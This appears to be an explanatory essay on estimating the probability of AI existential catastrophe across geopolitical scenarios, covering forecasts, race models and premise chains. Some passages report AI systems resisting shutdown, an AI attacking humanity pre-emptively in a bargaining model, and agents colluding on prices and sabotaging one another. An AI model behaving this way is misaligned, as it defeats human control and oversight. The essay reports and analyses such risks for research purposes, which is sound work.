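A longer history gives a higher figure. Great powers fought at least eight wars against each other between 1815 and 2026: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria and then against France, Russia against Japan, the two world wars, and Korea. Eight wars in 211 years implies about a 3.8% chance of war each year, or 29% over nine years. But all eight began by 1950. Had wars continued at the 1815–1953 rate, the chance of none in the next 73 years would have been only about 1%. Something has probably changed, and nuclear weapons are the usual explanation, so the lower figure is the better starting point. That figure still leaves out sabotage of AI projects, which has no comparable record because states have never raced to build superintelligence before. The probability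 for B should therefore be somewhat higher than for war alone.

Arms control gives a rough guide to the difference between C and D. Limited agreements on chemical and nuclear weapons came within a decade or two of their first large-scale use, while inspected limits on the leading powers took far longer. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915. States banned its use in 1925 but didn't sign a treaty requiring inspections and the destruction of stockpiles until 1993. A ban on most nuclear tests came 18 years after the first use of nuclear weapons in 1945. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, came after 42 years. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectors.

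On this pattern, partial coordination by 2035 would be ordinary and verified limits would be unusually quick. But three kinds of weapon are a tiny sample, and a serious scare can speed up agreement. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. An AI accident might have a similar effect, but a hotline doesn't limit weapons, so even this example is better evidence for C than for D.

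### Forecasts that nearly match

Existing forecasts can help if the person checks exactly what event each one covers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

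None of these figures can be used directly for scenario C, because LEAP's question covers different events. A single British restriction in 2029 would count for LEAP, but C requires the US or China to be delaying frontier models in 2034 or 2035. But C also includes limits on training, which LEAP's question leaves out. Panellists who expected early action pointed to the EU's new enforcement powers and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later action thought such voluntary restraint would replace government orders.

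Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count for LEAP, and wouldn't count towards scenario C, because the models had already been released. LEAP has also run a wave on security and geopolitics, which is the most likely place to find questions closer to scenario B.

The closest forecast for verified limits (D) is a looser match. In Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, 86 forecasters give a 35% chance that such a body will be set up with at least three G7 members. The body could exist without including China or limiting anyone, so D requires much more. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, respondents most often chose a deal between the US and China as the most likely trigger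 for a binding multilateral agreement. This suggests splitting the estimate for D into three parts: the chance of a US-China deal, the chance of verified limits if there is a deal, and the chance of verified limits if there isn't.

Another reason Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions is that a 20% chance of an event, by itself, gives a government little information about whether its actions would change that chance. AI may soon do much of this work. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists their skill at conditional questions among the problems researchers still have to study.

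The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* asked nearly 450 experts in late 2025 what the next ten years would bring, and their answers included a hot conflict over Taiwan. As with LEAP's vote shares, the share of experts who expect a war isn't the probability of that war. If every expert thought it was 45% likely, the share expecting it would be zero.

Even well-matched forecasts deserve less trust here than forecasts about technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's predictions from years before *AI 2027*. The technical claims mostly held up, but most of the political and geopolitical ones didn't. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is relevant because scenarios A to D are almost entirely about politics.

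Research on AI forecasting can't fill the gap yet. The RAND review mainly covers when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, and it excludes comparisons of national strategies. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers then checked it. Sarma and colleagues find that nobody can yet check the calibration of forecasts of that date either, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tested the most influential forecasting models. They also warn that forecasts can change what they predict, as when chipmakers turned Moore's Law from an observation into a target. Forecasts of an open race could have the same effect, because a government that is sure its rivals will race has a reason to race too.

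### Where American and Chinese talks stand

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two countries held their first AI dialogue, while Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Later that month the presidents agreed to set up what CBS News describes as a safety channel (2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

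At their third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the US had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

None of this meets the conditions for C, let alone D. A channel lets governments talk during a crisis, and unspecified guardrails can't delay a model. The chip controls are binding and slow Chinese developers, but they don't count either, because they are part of the competition between the two countries. If the world at the end of 2035 looked as it does in December 2026, the scenario would be an open race.

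The summits should still move some probability from A to C, because two governments that had ruled out any agreement would have little reason to set up a dialogue. Testing may be the most likely subject of a first real agreement. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* identifies testing frontier models before release as the strongest point the two sides share. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days' access to such models before they come out. If the framework became binding and the government used it to hold back a dangerous model, the US would have the kind of rule that C requires.

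The summits should raise the probability of verified limits (D) much less. Inspectors would need agreed definitions of what to inspect, and the leaders haven't publicly settled what superintelligence is. A text that defined a limit on training and named who would check it would be far stronger evidence for D than another summit.

### Turning the evidence into weights

The reading order in the table also gives a convenient order for the judgments. A person can start with the probability of B by the end of 2035. Next they suppose that B doesn't happen and ask how likely D is, then suppose that neither happens and ask about C, and so on. Writing b for the probability of B, and d for the probability of D if there is no B, the first two weights are

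P(B) = b and P(D) = (1 − b) × d.

If c is the probability of C when neither B nor D happens, then P(C) = (1 − b) × (1 − d) × c. The last question, how likely an open race is if none of B, C or D happens, divides the remaining probability between A and E. The five weights automatically add up to 100%, and each answer is a single judgment that can be compared with relevant history and forecasts.

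## Judging how dangerous each scenario would be

Once each scenario has a weight, a person needs to judge its conditional risk. The five example scenarios describe the world at the end of 2035, but a P(doom) with a deadline of 2100 also has to cover the 65 years after that. The conditional risk of verified limits, for example, has to account for the chance that the treaty collapses in 2050 and everyone starts racing again.

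### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The best recent forecasts of this conditional kind come from LEAP's ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The organisers asked how likely an AI-related global catastrophe would be if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and if it was rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

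| AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 and by 5 for the later dates. Most of the risk in the rapid scenario comes after 2030, so the typical expert doesn't expect very capable AI to cause a catastrophe immediately.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The panel's median expert thought a smaller disaster was likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

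These figures measure the risk of global catastrophe, so they can't be used directly in the scenario set. Multiplying the 10% by the crude ratios of extinction to catastrophe from the 2022 tournament (about 30% for experts and 11% for superforecasters) gives an extinction risk of roughly 3% or 1%. The risk of permanent disempowerment would still need to be added.

The bigger obstacle is that LEAP's scenarios vary the speed of AI progress and not how much states and developers cooperate. An open race could be slow if the technology proves difficult, and a treaty could follow several years of rapid progress. To use the figures, a person has to judge how likely rapid progress is in each scenario. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it is 60% likely in an open race and 10% likely under verified limits, and that progress is otherwise slow. The chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 would then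 be

0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 6.8%

in the race and 2.8% under the limits. This assumes that a treaty matters only because it slows AI down. The same panel also expects speed to have large benefits, which the risk figures leave out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert put American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

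The expert survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland (2026) comes closer to varying what people do about the danger. The experts thought that if nobody acts over the next five years, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk would be more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a mitigation need not involve agreement between rivals.

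### Conditional risk is not the effect of a policy

The LEAP forecasters' reasons point to a causal mechanism, but their numbers alone can't establish that rapid progress causes a fivefold increase in risk. The blogger Dynomight explains why in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay about using betting markets to make decisions. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

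Forecasts about politics have the same problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses the example of a hypothetical market on whether the US will suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton becomes president. The market's price is a poor guide for voters because one unknown fact, whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea, affects both the election and the chance of an attack.

For AI treaties, the unknown fact might be how hard advanced AI is to control. Governments are more likely to agree on limits if AI has already frightened them. Here is an invented example in which a treaty halves the risk whether AI is hard or easy to control:

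| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a treaty | 40% | 10% |
| Risk with a treaty | 15% | 1% |
| Risk without a treaty | 30% | 2% |

A treaty happens in 25% of all cases, and in four-fifths of those AI is hard to control. The conditional risk with a treaty is therefore (0.20 × 15% + 0.05 × 1%) / 0.25 = 12.2%. Without one it is 13.2%, which is almost the same, even though the treaty works very well.

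Someone calculating P(doom) should use 12.2% and 13.2%, because the calculation depends on the risk in the worlds where treaties actually happen. The decision whether to support a treaty depends instead on the treaty's effect, which is to halve the risk. Many arguments about cooperation and risk go wrong because people switch between the two. To avoid this, a person can ask separately what the world must have been like for each scenario to come about and how the scenario itself then changes the danger.

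### How a race could raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical account of racing. In its model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

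A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same s. One team now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each win taken from a rival gains the team se. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Nobody has a reason to change once the gain equals the cost:

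(ε/μ) × se = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know everyone's capabilities. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
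| Enmity 1, everyone knows all capabilities | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, everyone knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and, surprisingly, more information about capabilities all raise the risk. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost none.

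The model is useful for comparing scenarios. It gives reason to think that an open race among five bitter rivals is more dangerous than one between two moderately friendly ones, and that partial coordination might help even if it only reduces enmity. Its percentages aren't forecasts. The 0% appears only because the model assumes that full precautions remove all danger, and nobody knows how to achieve that for real systems.

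People who feared extinction might not race like this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that can be much worse than losing. If the states consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they worry about it less and are nearly level, both race. In between, both would prefer a mutual pause, but each fears being the only one to stop. In another case, the leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it.

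*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that rivals race however large the catastrophe. Both sides suffer the catastrophe no matter which of them causes it, so it doesn't affect either side's choice between moving first and moving second. Which conclusion is right depends on whether one side's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely or only lets the other side cause it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the first possibility, arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so restraint can slow both sides.

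*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down and watch each other over time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a danger of disaster whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome under some further conditions. When it is high, unlimited racing is not stable. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing (holding AI back until safety catches up) can be stable, so equally dangerous technology could lead to an open race or to restraint.

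If this is right, a race is some evidence that the racers consider the danger low. It is weak evidence that the danger is low, partly because the firms in the model count only their lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Governments might also race even if they consider the danger high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the US and China to work together on safety research.

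Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer, but in their model teams choose a safety level once and can't punish each other later. Those teams use information to judge how hard they have to race. In a repeated contest, each side can also use it to check that the other is holding back. Openness should therefore lower the risk much more under verified limits, where there is an agreement to check, than in an open race.

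### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

Political scientists have long asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. One standard answer is the bargaining model, which Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and whose goals conflict with ours.

Two sides want to divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, side A wins everything with probability p, but the war destroys a share d of the pot. With p = 50% and d = 20%, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Both sides would do better with any deal that gives each more than 40%. Less destructive wars leave less room for a deal, since the range of acceptable splits is as wide as the share war would destroy.

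Private information can remove this range. If both sides think they have a 65% chance of winning, each demands at least 0.65 × 0.8 = 52% of the pot, and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements between people and AI systems because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may reason very differently. Each side also has a motive to bluff.

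The other problem is commitment, because nothing would hold an AI to a promise not to use strength it gains later. Suppose humanity would win a war today with probability 80% but expects that to fall to 30% as AI improves. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pot. Once power has shifted, the AI side could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% by fighting, so humanity could keep at most 44% in a deal. If most of what matters lies in the future, humanity has a reason to attack early, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) argues that researchers have neglected the possibility of an AI trying to eliminate people because it sees them as a threat to its existence.

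Some bargains would shift power between the parties. For example, an AI system that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, which makes compromise difficult.

Goldstein also worries that such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare cities or avoid certain weapons because each side has similar things to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. This matters for existential risk because humanity could probably recover from a limited war.

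The argument applies only to a middle range of AI power, because much weaker systems couldn't fight a war and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. Goldstein also assumes that the goals conflict, so a person who expects AI developers to solve that problem should give this route to catastrophe a low probability in every scenario. To someone who doesn't expect that, the open race looks more dangerous than verified limits, because sudden improvements in AI make promises hard to keep.

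The bargaining model was built for states and explains why great-power conflict could begin over AI. A state that expects an AI project to make its rival unbeatable has a reason to strike before that happens. Goldstein's example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Inspections can help with the information problem, but they don't stop power from shifting unless an agreement also limits how fast AI improves.

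### When many AI systems interact

AI systems could also cause harm through their dealings with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, systems with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for others. Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

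To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained models. For conflict, they cite an experiment in which language models shared fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the best models kept the resource from running out only 54% of the time. In a simulation of eight countries, all five models tested showed some escalation, even when peaceful options were available. On collusion, they report that German petrol stations in markets with two competitors increased their margins by 28% after adopting pricing algorithms.

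Those models are now old, but the problems persist. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises research by Anthropic in which Claude agents colluded on prices and, when their goals were incompatible, escalated to sabotage. In a task where one agent held a fact the group needed, accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85% depending on the model. Agents built on the same model also tended to make the same choices, so many of them could make the same bad decision.

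None of these experiments came close to endangering humanity, so they show only that the failures can happen. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion could get worse because more capable agents can pursue harmful goals more effectively.

Different scenarios should produce different failures. An open race leads to many AI systems working for rival owners, which makes conflict more likely. A single national or international project might run millions of copies of one model, and if that model is untrustworthy, its copies could have good opportunities to collude. Collusion matters for safety because developers often rely on one AI system to check another's work.

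AI could also make human agreements safer. Hammond and colleagues note that it could mediate, search for compromises and monitor compliance. Someone who expects this under partial coordination or verified limits should also ask who checks the monitors, and whether the two sides' monitors are built on the same model.

### When cooperation is dangerous and rivalry helps

Most of the mechanisms so far suggest that cooperation lowers risk, but a person estimating the risk shouldn't assume this, because an agreement could, for example, concentrate power. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading firms and their profits. The existential version of this worry is that two governments, or a few licensed companies, could keep the only advanced AI and use it to rule everyone else permanently.

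How much riskier this makes verified limits depends on their terms. A cap that binds the strongest developers gives them less power than a ban on newcomers would. Competition doesn't rule out tyranny either, since one competitor may win. LEAP's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies among today's top ten economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

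Agreements can also fail suddenly. If a treaty froze the training of frontier models in 2032 while chips and algorithms kept improving, its collapse in 2045 could let developers make up years of progress within months. The world might then have less time to adapt than in a steady race, but safety researchers would have had 13 extra years. Whether the delay helps on balance depends on how they used that time and on whether the treaty also limited the supply of chips. A pause also doesn't make the world safe immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI systems that are already ahead of safety research stay dangerous until the research catches up.

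Rivalry can encourage restraint. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can lead firms to hold back now, and in the theory of "mutual assured AI malfunction", the threat of sabotage also encourages restraint. Threats that work lower the conditional risk of an open race or partial coordination. The great-power conflict scenario includes only cases where deterrence failed, so successful deterrence shouldn't lower the estimate of its conditional risk.

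An actual war might still delay dangerous AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that there is a decent chance of a conflict over Taiwan before either side takes human-level AI very seriously. If major powers joined in, such a war could disrupt chip production for years. But a delay prevents a catastrophe only if people use it well, and states that had just fought each other would find it harder to agree on limits to AI. They would also have urgent reasons to give AI a larger role in their armed forces. A person could reasonably judge AI risk to be higher or lower after an early war than in an open race. If the war itself might end humanity, whether that risk counts as AI risk depends on the rule for attributing catastrophes to AI.

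A last argument for rivalry is that several equally strong developers or states can keep any one of them from dominating. This is somewhat persuasive as an argument about permanent dictatorship. But Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly equal, and a balance among rivals offers little protection if none of them can control their AI. How a person weighs these points depends on whether they are more afraid of what people will do with AI or of losing control of it.

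This kind of judgment matters most for the remainder, which includes both a future in which one developer has won outright, which could be among the most dangerous outcomes on the list, and one in which AI progress has stalled, which could be among the safest. The remainder's conditional risk is the average of the risks in these two futures, weighted by how likely each is within the remainder.

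## Combining the scenarios into one probability

P(doom) is a weighted average too, taken over the conditional risks of all five scenarios. Any existential catastrophe has to fall within exactly one scenario. The chance of a catastrophe in an open race, for example, is the chance of an open race times the conditional risk there. Writing X for the catastrophe,

P(X) = P(A) × P(X given A) + P(B) × P(X given B) + … + P(E) × P(X given E).

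Mathematicians call this the law of total probability.

### The five scenarios in numbers

The figures in this table illustrate the method and are not forecasts. The risks are for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Scenario | Probability | Conditional risk | Probability × risk | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open race | 50% | 20% | 10.0% | 61% |
| B. Great-power conflict | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 18% |
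| C. Partial coordination | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 15% |
| D. Verified limits | 10% | 4% | 0.4% | 2% |
| E. Remainder | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.4% | 100% (before rounding) |

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 500 have an open race, and 100 of those end in catastrophe. Great-power conflict happens in 100, and 30 of those end in catastrophe. Across all five scenarios, 164 futures end in catastrophe, so P(doom) is 16.4%.

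Great-power conflict (scenario B) has a 10% probability but accounts for 18% of the risk, because 30 of the 164 catastrophes happen there. So someone who learned only that a catastrophe had happened should think there is an 18% chance that the world had been in scenario B.

If a person moves probability from one scenario to another, their total risk estimate changes by the amount moved times the difference between the two scenarios' risks. Moving ten percentage points from the open race to partial coordination lowers the total by 0.10 × (20% − 10%), or one percentage point, to 15.4%. This calculation shows how the estimate should change when the person changes their mind about politics, and doesn't measure the effect of a policy that brings about coordination.

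If a person changes a conditional risk instead, the total changes by that scenario's probability times the change. Raising the risk in great-power conflict from 30% to 60% adds 3 percentage points (0.10 × 30), for a total of 19.4%.

These rules show which disagreements affect the total most. The 10% for great-power conflict is arguably too low, since the rule of succession gave about 11% for war alone, without sabotage. But raising it to 15% and lowering the open race by the same amount adds only half a point to the total, because the two scenarios carry fairly similar risks. The remainder could matter more, even though its probability is only 5%. The total would be 15.9% if the remainder were perfectly safe and 20.9% if it were certain to end in catastrophe.

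An average can't be lower than its lowest input or higher than its highest. With these conditional risks, P(doom) has to be between 4% and 30%, however likely a person thinks wars and treaties are.

The decimal point in 16.4% also suggests more precision than the inputs have. If every conditional risk could be half or twice as high, the total could be anywhere from 8% to 33%.

### A chain of premises

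Some well-known estimates use a chain of premises that all have to be true. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The estimate leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

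The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the argument's premises, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

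| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
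| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Before then, Carlsmith's best guess had moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood, and low and high values for the original premises had given results from about 1% to 40%. The original probability for the first premise also looks dated after five years of rapid progress in AI. Someone who now considers that premise certain and keeps Carlsmith's other original figures gets 7.9%.

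A chain of premises can be rewritten as a set of scenarios, divided by which premise fails first. On Carlsmith's original figures, there is a 35% chance that the first premise fails, and the chance that the first failure comes later is 13% for the second premise, 31% for the third, 7% for the fourth, 8% for the fifth and 0.3% for the sixth. The remaining 5% is the chance that all six hold, which is the catastrophe. Multiplying the premises' probabilities assumes zero risk in the other six scenarios, which is too low, because AI could also seize power in ways that don't fit all six premises. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two. An average risk of 2% across those six scenarios would add about two percentage points.

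Conflict and cooperation affect this chain mostly through the fourth premise. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination, and expected less responsible developers to deploy risky systems and pressure others to follow. A person could instead calculate the chain separately for each scenario. If verified limits cut the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to a hypothetical 30% and left the others unchanged, the result for that scenario would be 2.4%.

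The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that dangerous systems would be attractive to build, but much less worried about what would happen next. They gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Given those three, they gave the last three a combined probability of only 0.5%, about one-fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%.

Part of that gap comes from value judgments. Carlsmith regards the sixth premise, that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a philosophical question. If any permanent and severe loss of humanity's power counts as an existential catastrophe, the premise is true by definition, and the products become 5.4% and 0.5%.

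The superforecasters' overall estimate was also five times the product of their medians. This can happen even when each forecaster's estimates are consistent. Suppose one forecaster answers two questions with 10% and 90%, a second with 90% and 10%, and a third with 10% for both. The median for each question is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

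### Ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could avoid destruction. They describe four ways:

- In a technical plateau, science never produces extremely powerful AI.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it.
- With alignment, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- With oversight, people reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

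Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Each probability of success assumes that the earlier ones on the list have failed, so P(doom) is the product of the four chances of failure. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for five imaginary people:

| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
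| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The alignment fan's P(doom) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, but by a factor of 6,561 on P(doom). A sixth person, who gives each story a probability of between 5% and 25%, should have a P(doom) of between 32% and 81%. The preprint mistakenly gives the low end as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.

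Cappelen and colleagues think P(doom) is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of preventing extremely powerful AI, there is at least a 20% chance that it arrives. Keeping P(doom) below 5% then requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. The arithmetic is right, but a reader who gives the plateaus a 90% chance needs only more than 50% confidence in alignment or oversight.

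The result also can't be compared directly with an estimate for 2100. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and define "doom" as extinction, a drastic and very long fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count political control by AI alone. Over such a long period, a treaty counts as a cultural plateau only if it lasts almost indefinitely, so the scenario of verified limits in 2035 would usually be only a delay.

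People can easily forget that each probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. If the world couldn't agree on a ban, rivals may well be racing. Alignment could then be less likely to work than it is overall, and that lower probability belongs in the product.

### A tree to fill in

In 2026, participants in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, published an online tree in which people enter their own probabilities. Herrington explains in *We made a map of the doom debate* that users first choose a danger, such as human extinction, and a period, such as 30 years. Each split in the tree divides the possible worlds into those with a given property and those without it. The website applies the law of total probability at each split.

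The first split separates cases where AI makes the danger more likely from cases where it doesn't. The second divides the cases where it does by whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or from several. The third divides the single-system cases by whether the AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing. A simple missile-warning system with the power to retaliate would have no such model. The last split separates AIs that have such a model and expect the danger to happen from those that have one but bring the danger about by mistake. The group had hardly considered mistakes by otherwise well-behaved AI before building the tree, and came to think them much more likely.

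The website can also compare two people's answers to find their cruxes, the questions on which a different answer would substantially change their estimates. In one example, person A puts the risk within the multiple-AI branch at 10% and person B puts it at 15%. If A adopted B's figure, A's total would rise by 2.2 percentage points. If B adopted A's figure, B's total would fall by 2.4 points. The effects differ because A gives the branch a probability of about 44% (2.2 / 5) and B gives it about 48% (2.4 / 5).

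Commenters mostly objected to the choice of splits. Several thought the AI's beliefs about the danger were irrelevant. One said their estimate depended mainly on whether governments would agree on a strong ban and on how difficult alignment is, but the tree includes neither. Herrington's group wanted a structure that people with very different views could all accept, but a question that is essential to one person can be meaningless to another. Someone building a tree only for themselves can split on whatever they think matters most, including conflict and cooperation.

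### Do long chains force low answers?

Suppose someone has no idea what to answer and says 50% to every question. The result depends heavily on the structure:

| Structure | Calculation | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of six premises | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| Four survival stories | 0.5⁴ | 6.25% |
| Scenario set, every conditional risk 50% | Average of 50%s | 50% |
| Six independent dangers, any of which is enough | 1 − 0.5⁶ | 98.4% |

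Critics of long chains of probabilities warn of the multiple-stage fallacy, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes as listing the stages an outcome has to pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. The standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance. Arbital objects to the odds for the last two stages more than to the 2% itself. If Trump had survived the first four stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chance of surviving the other two should have been well above the 25% that even odds imply.

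The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Imagine that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step is 50% likely, and multiplying gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%.

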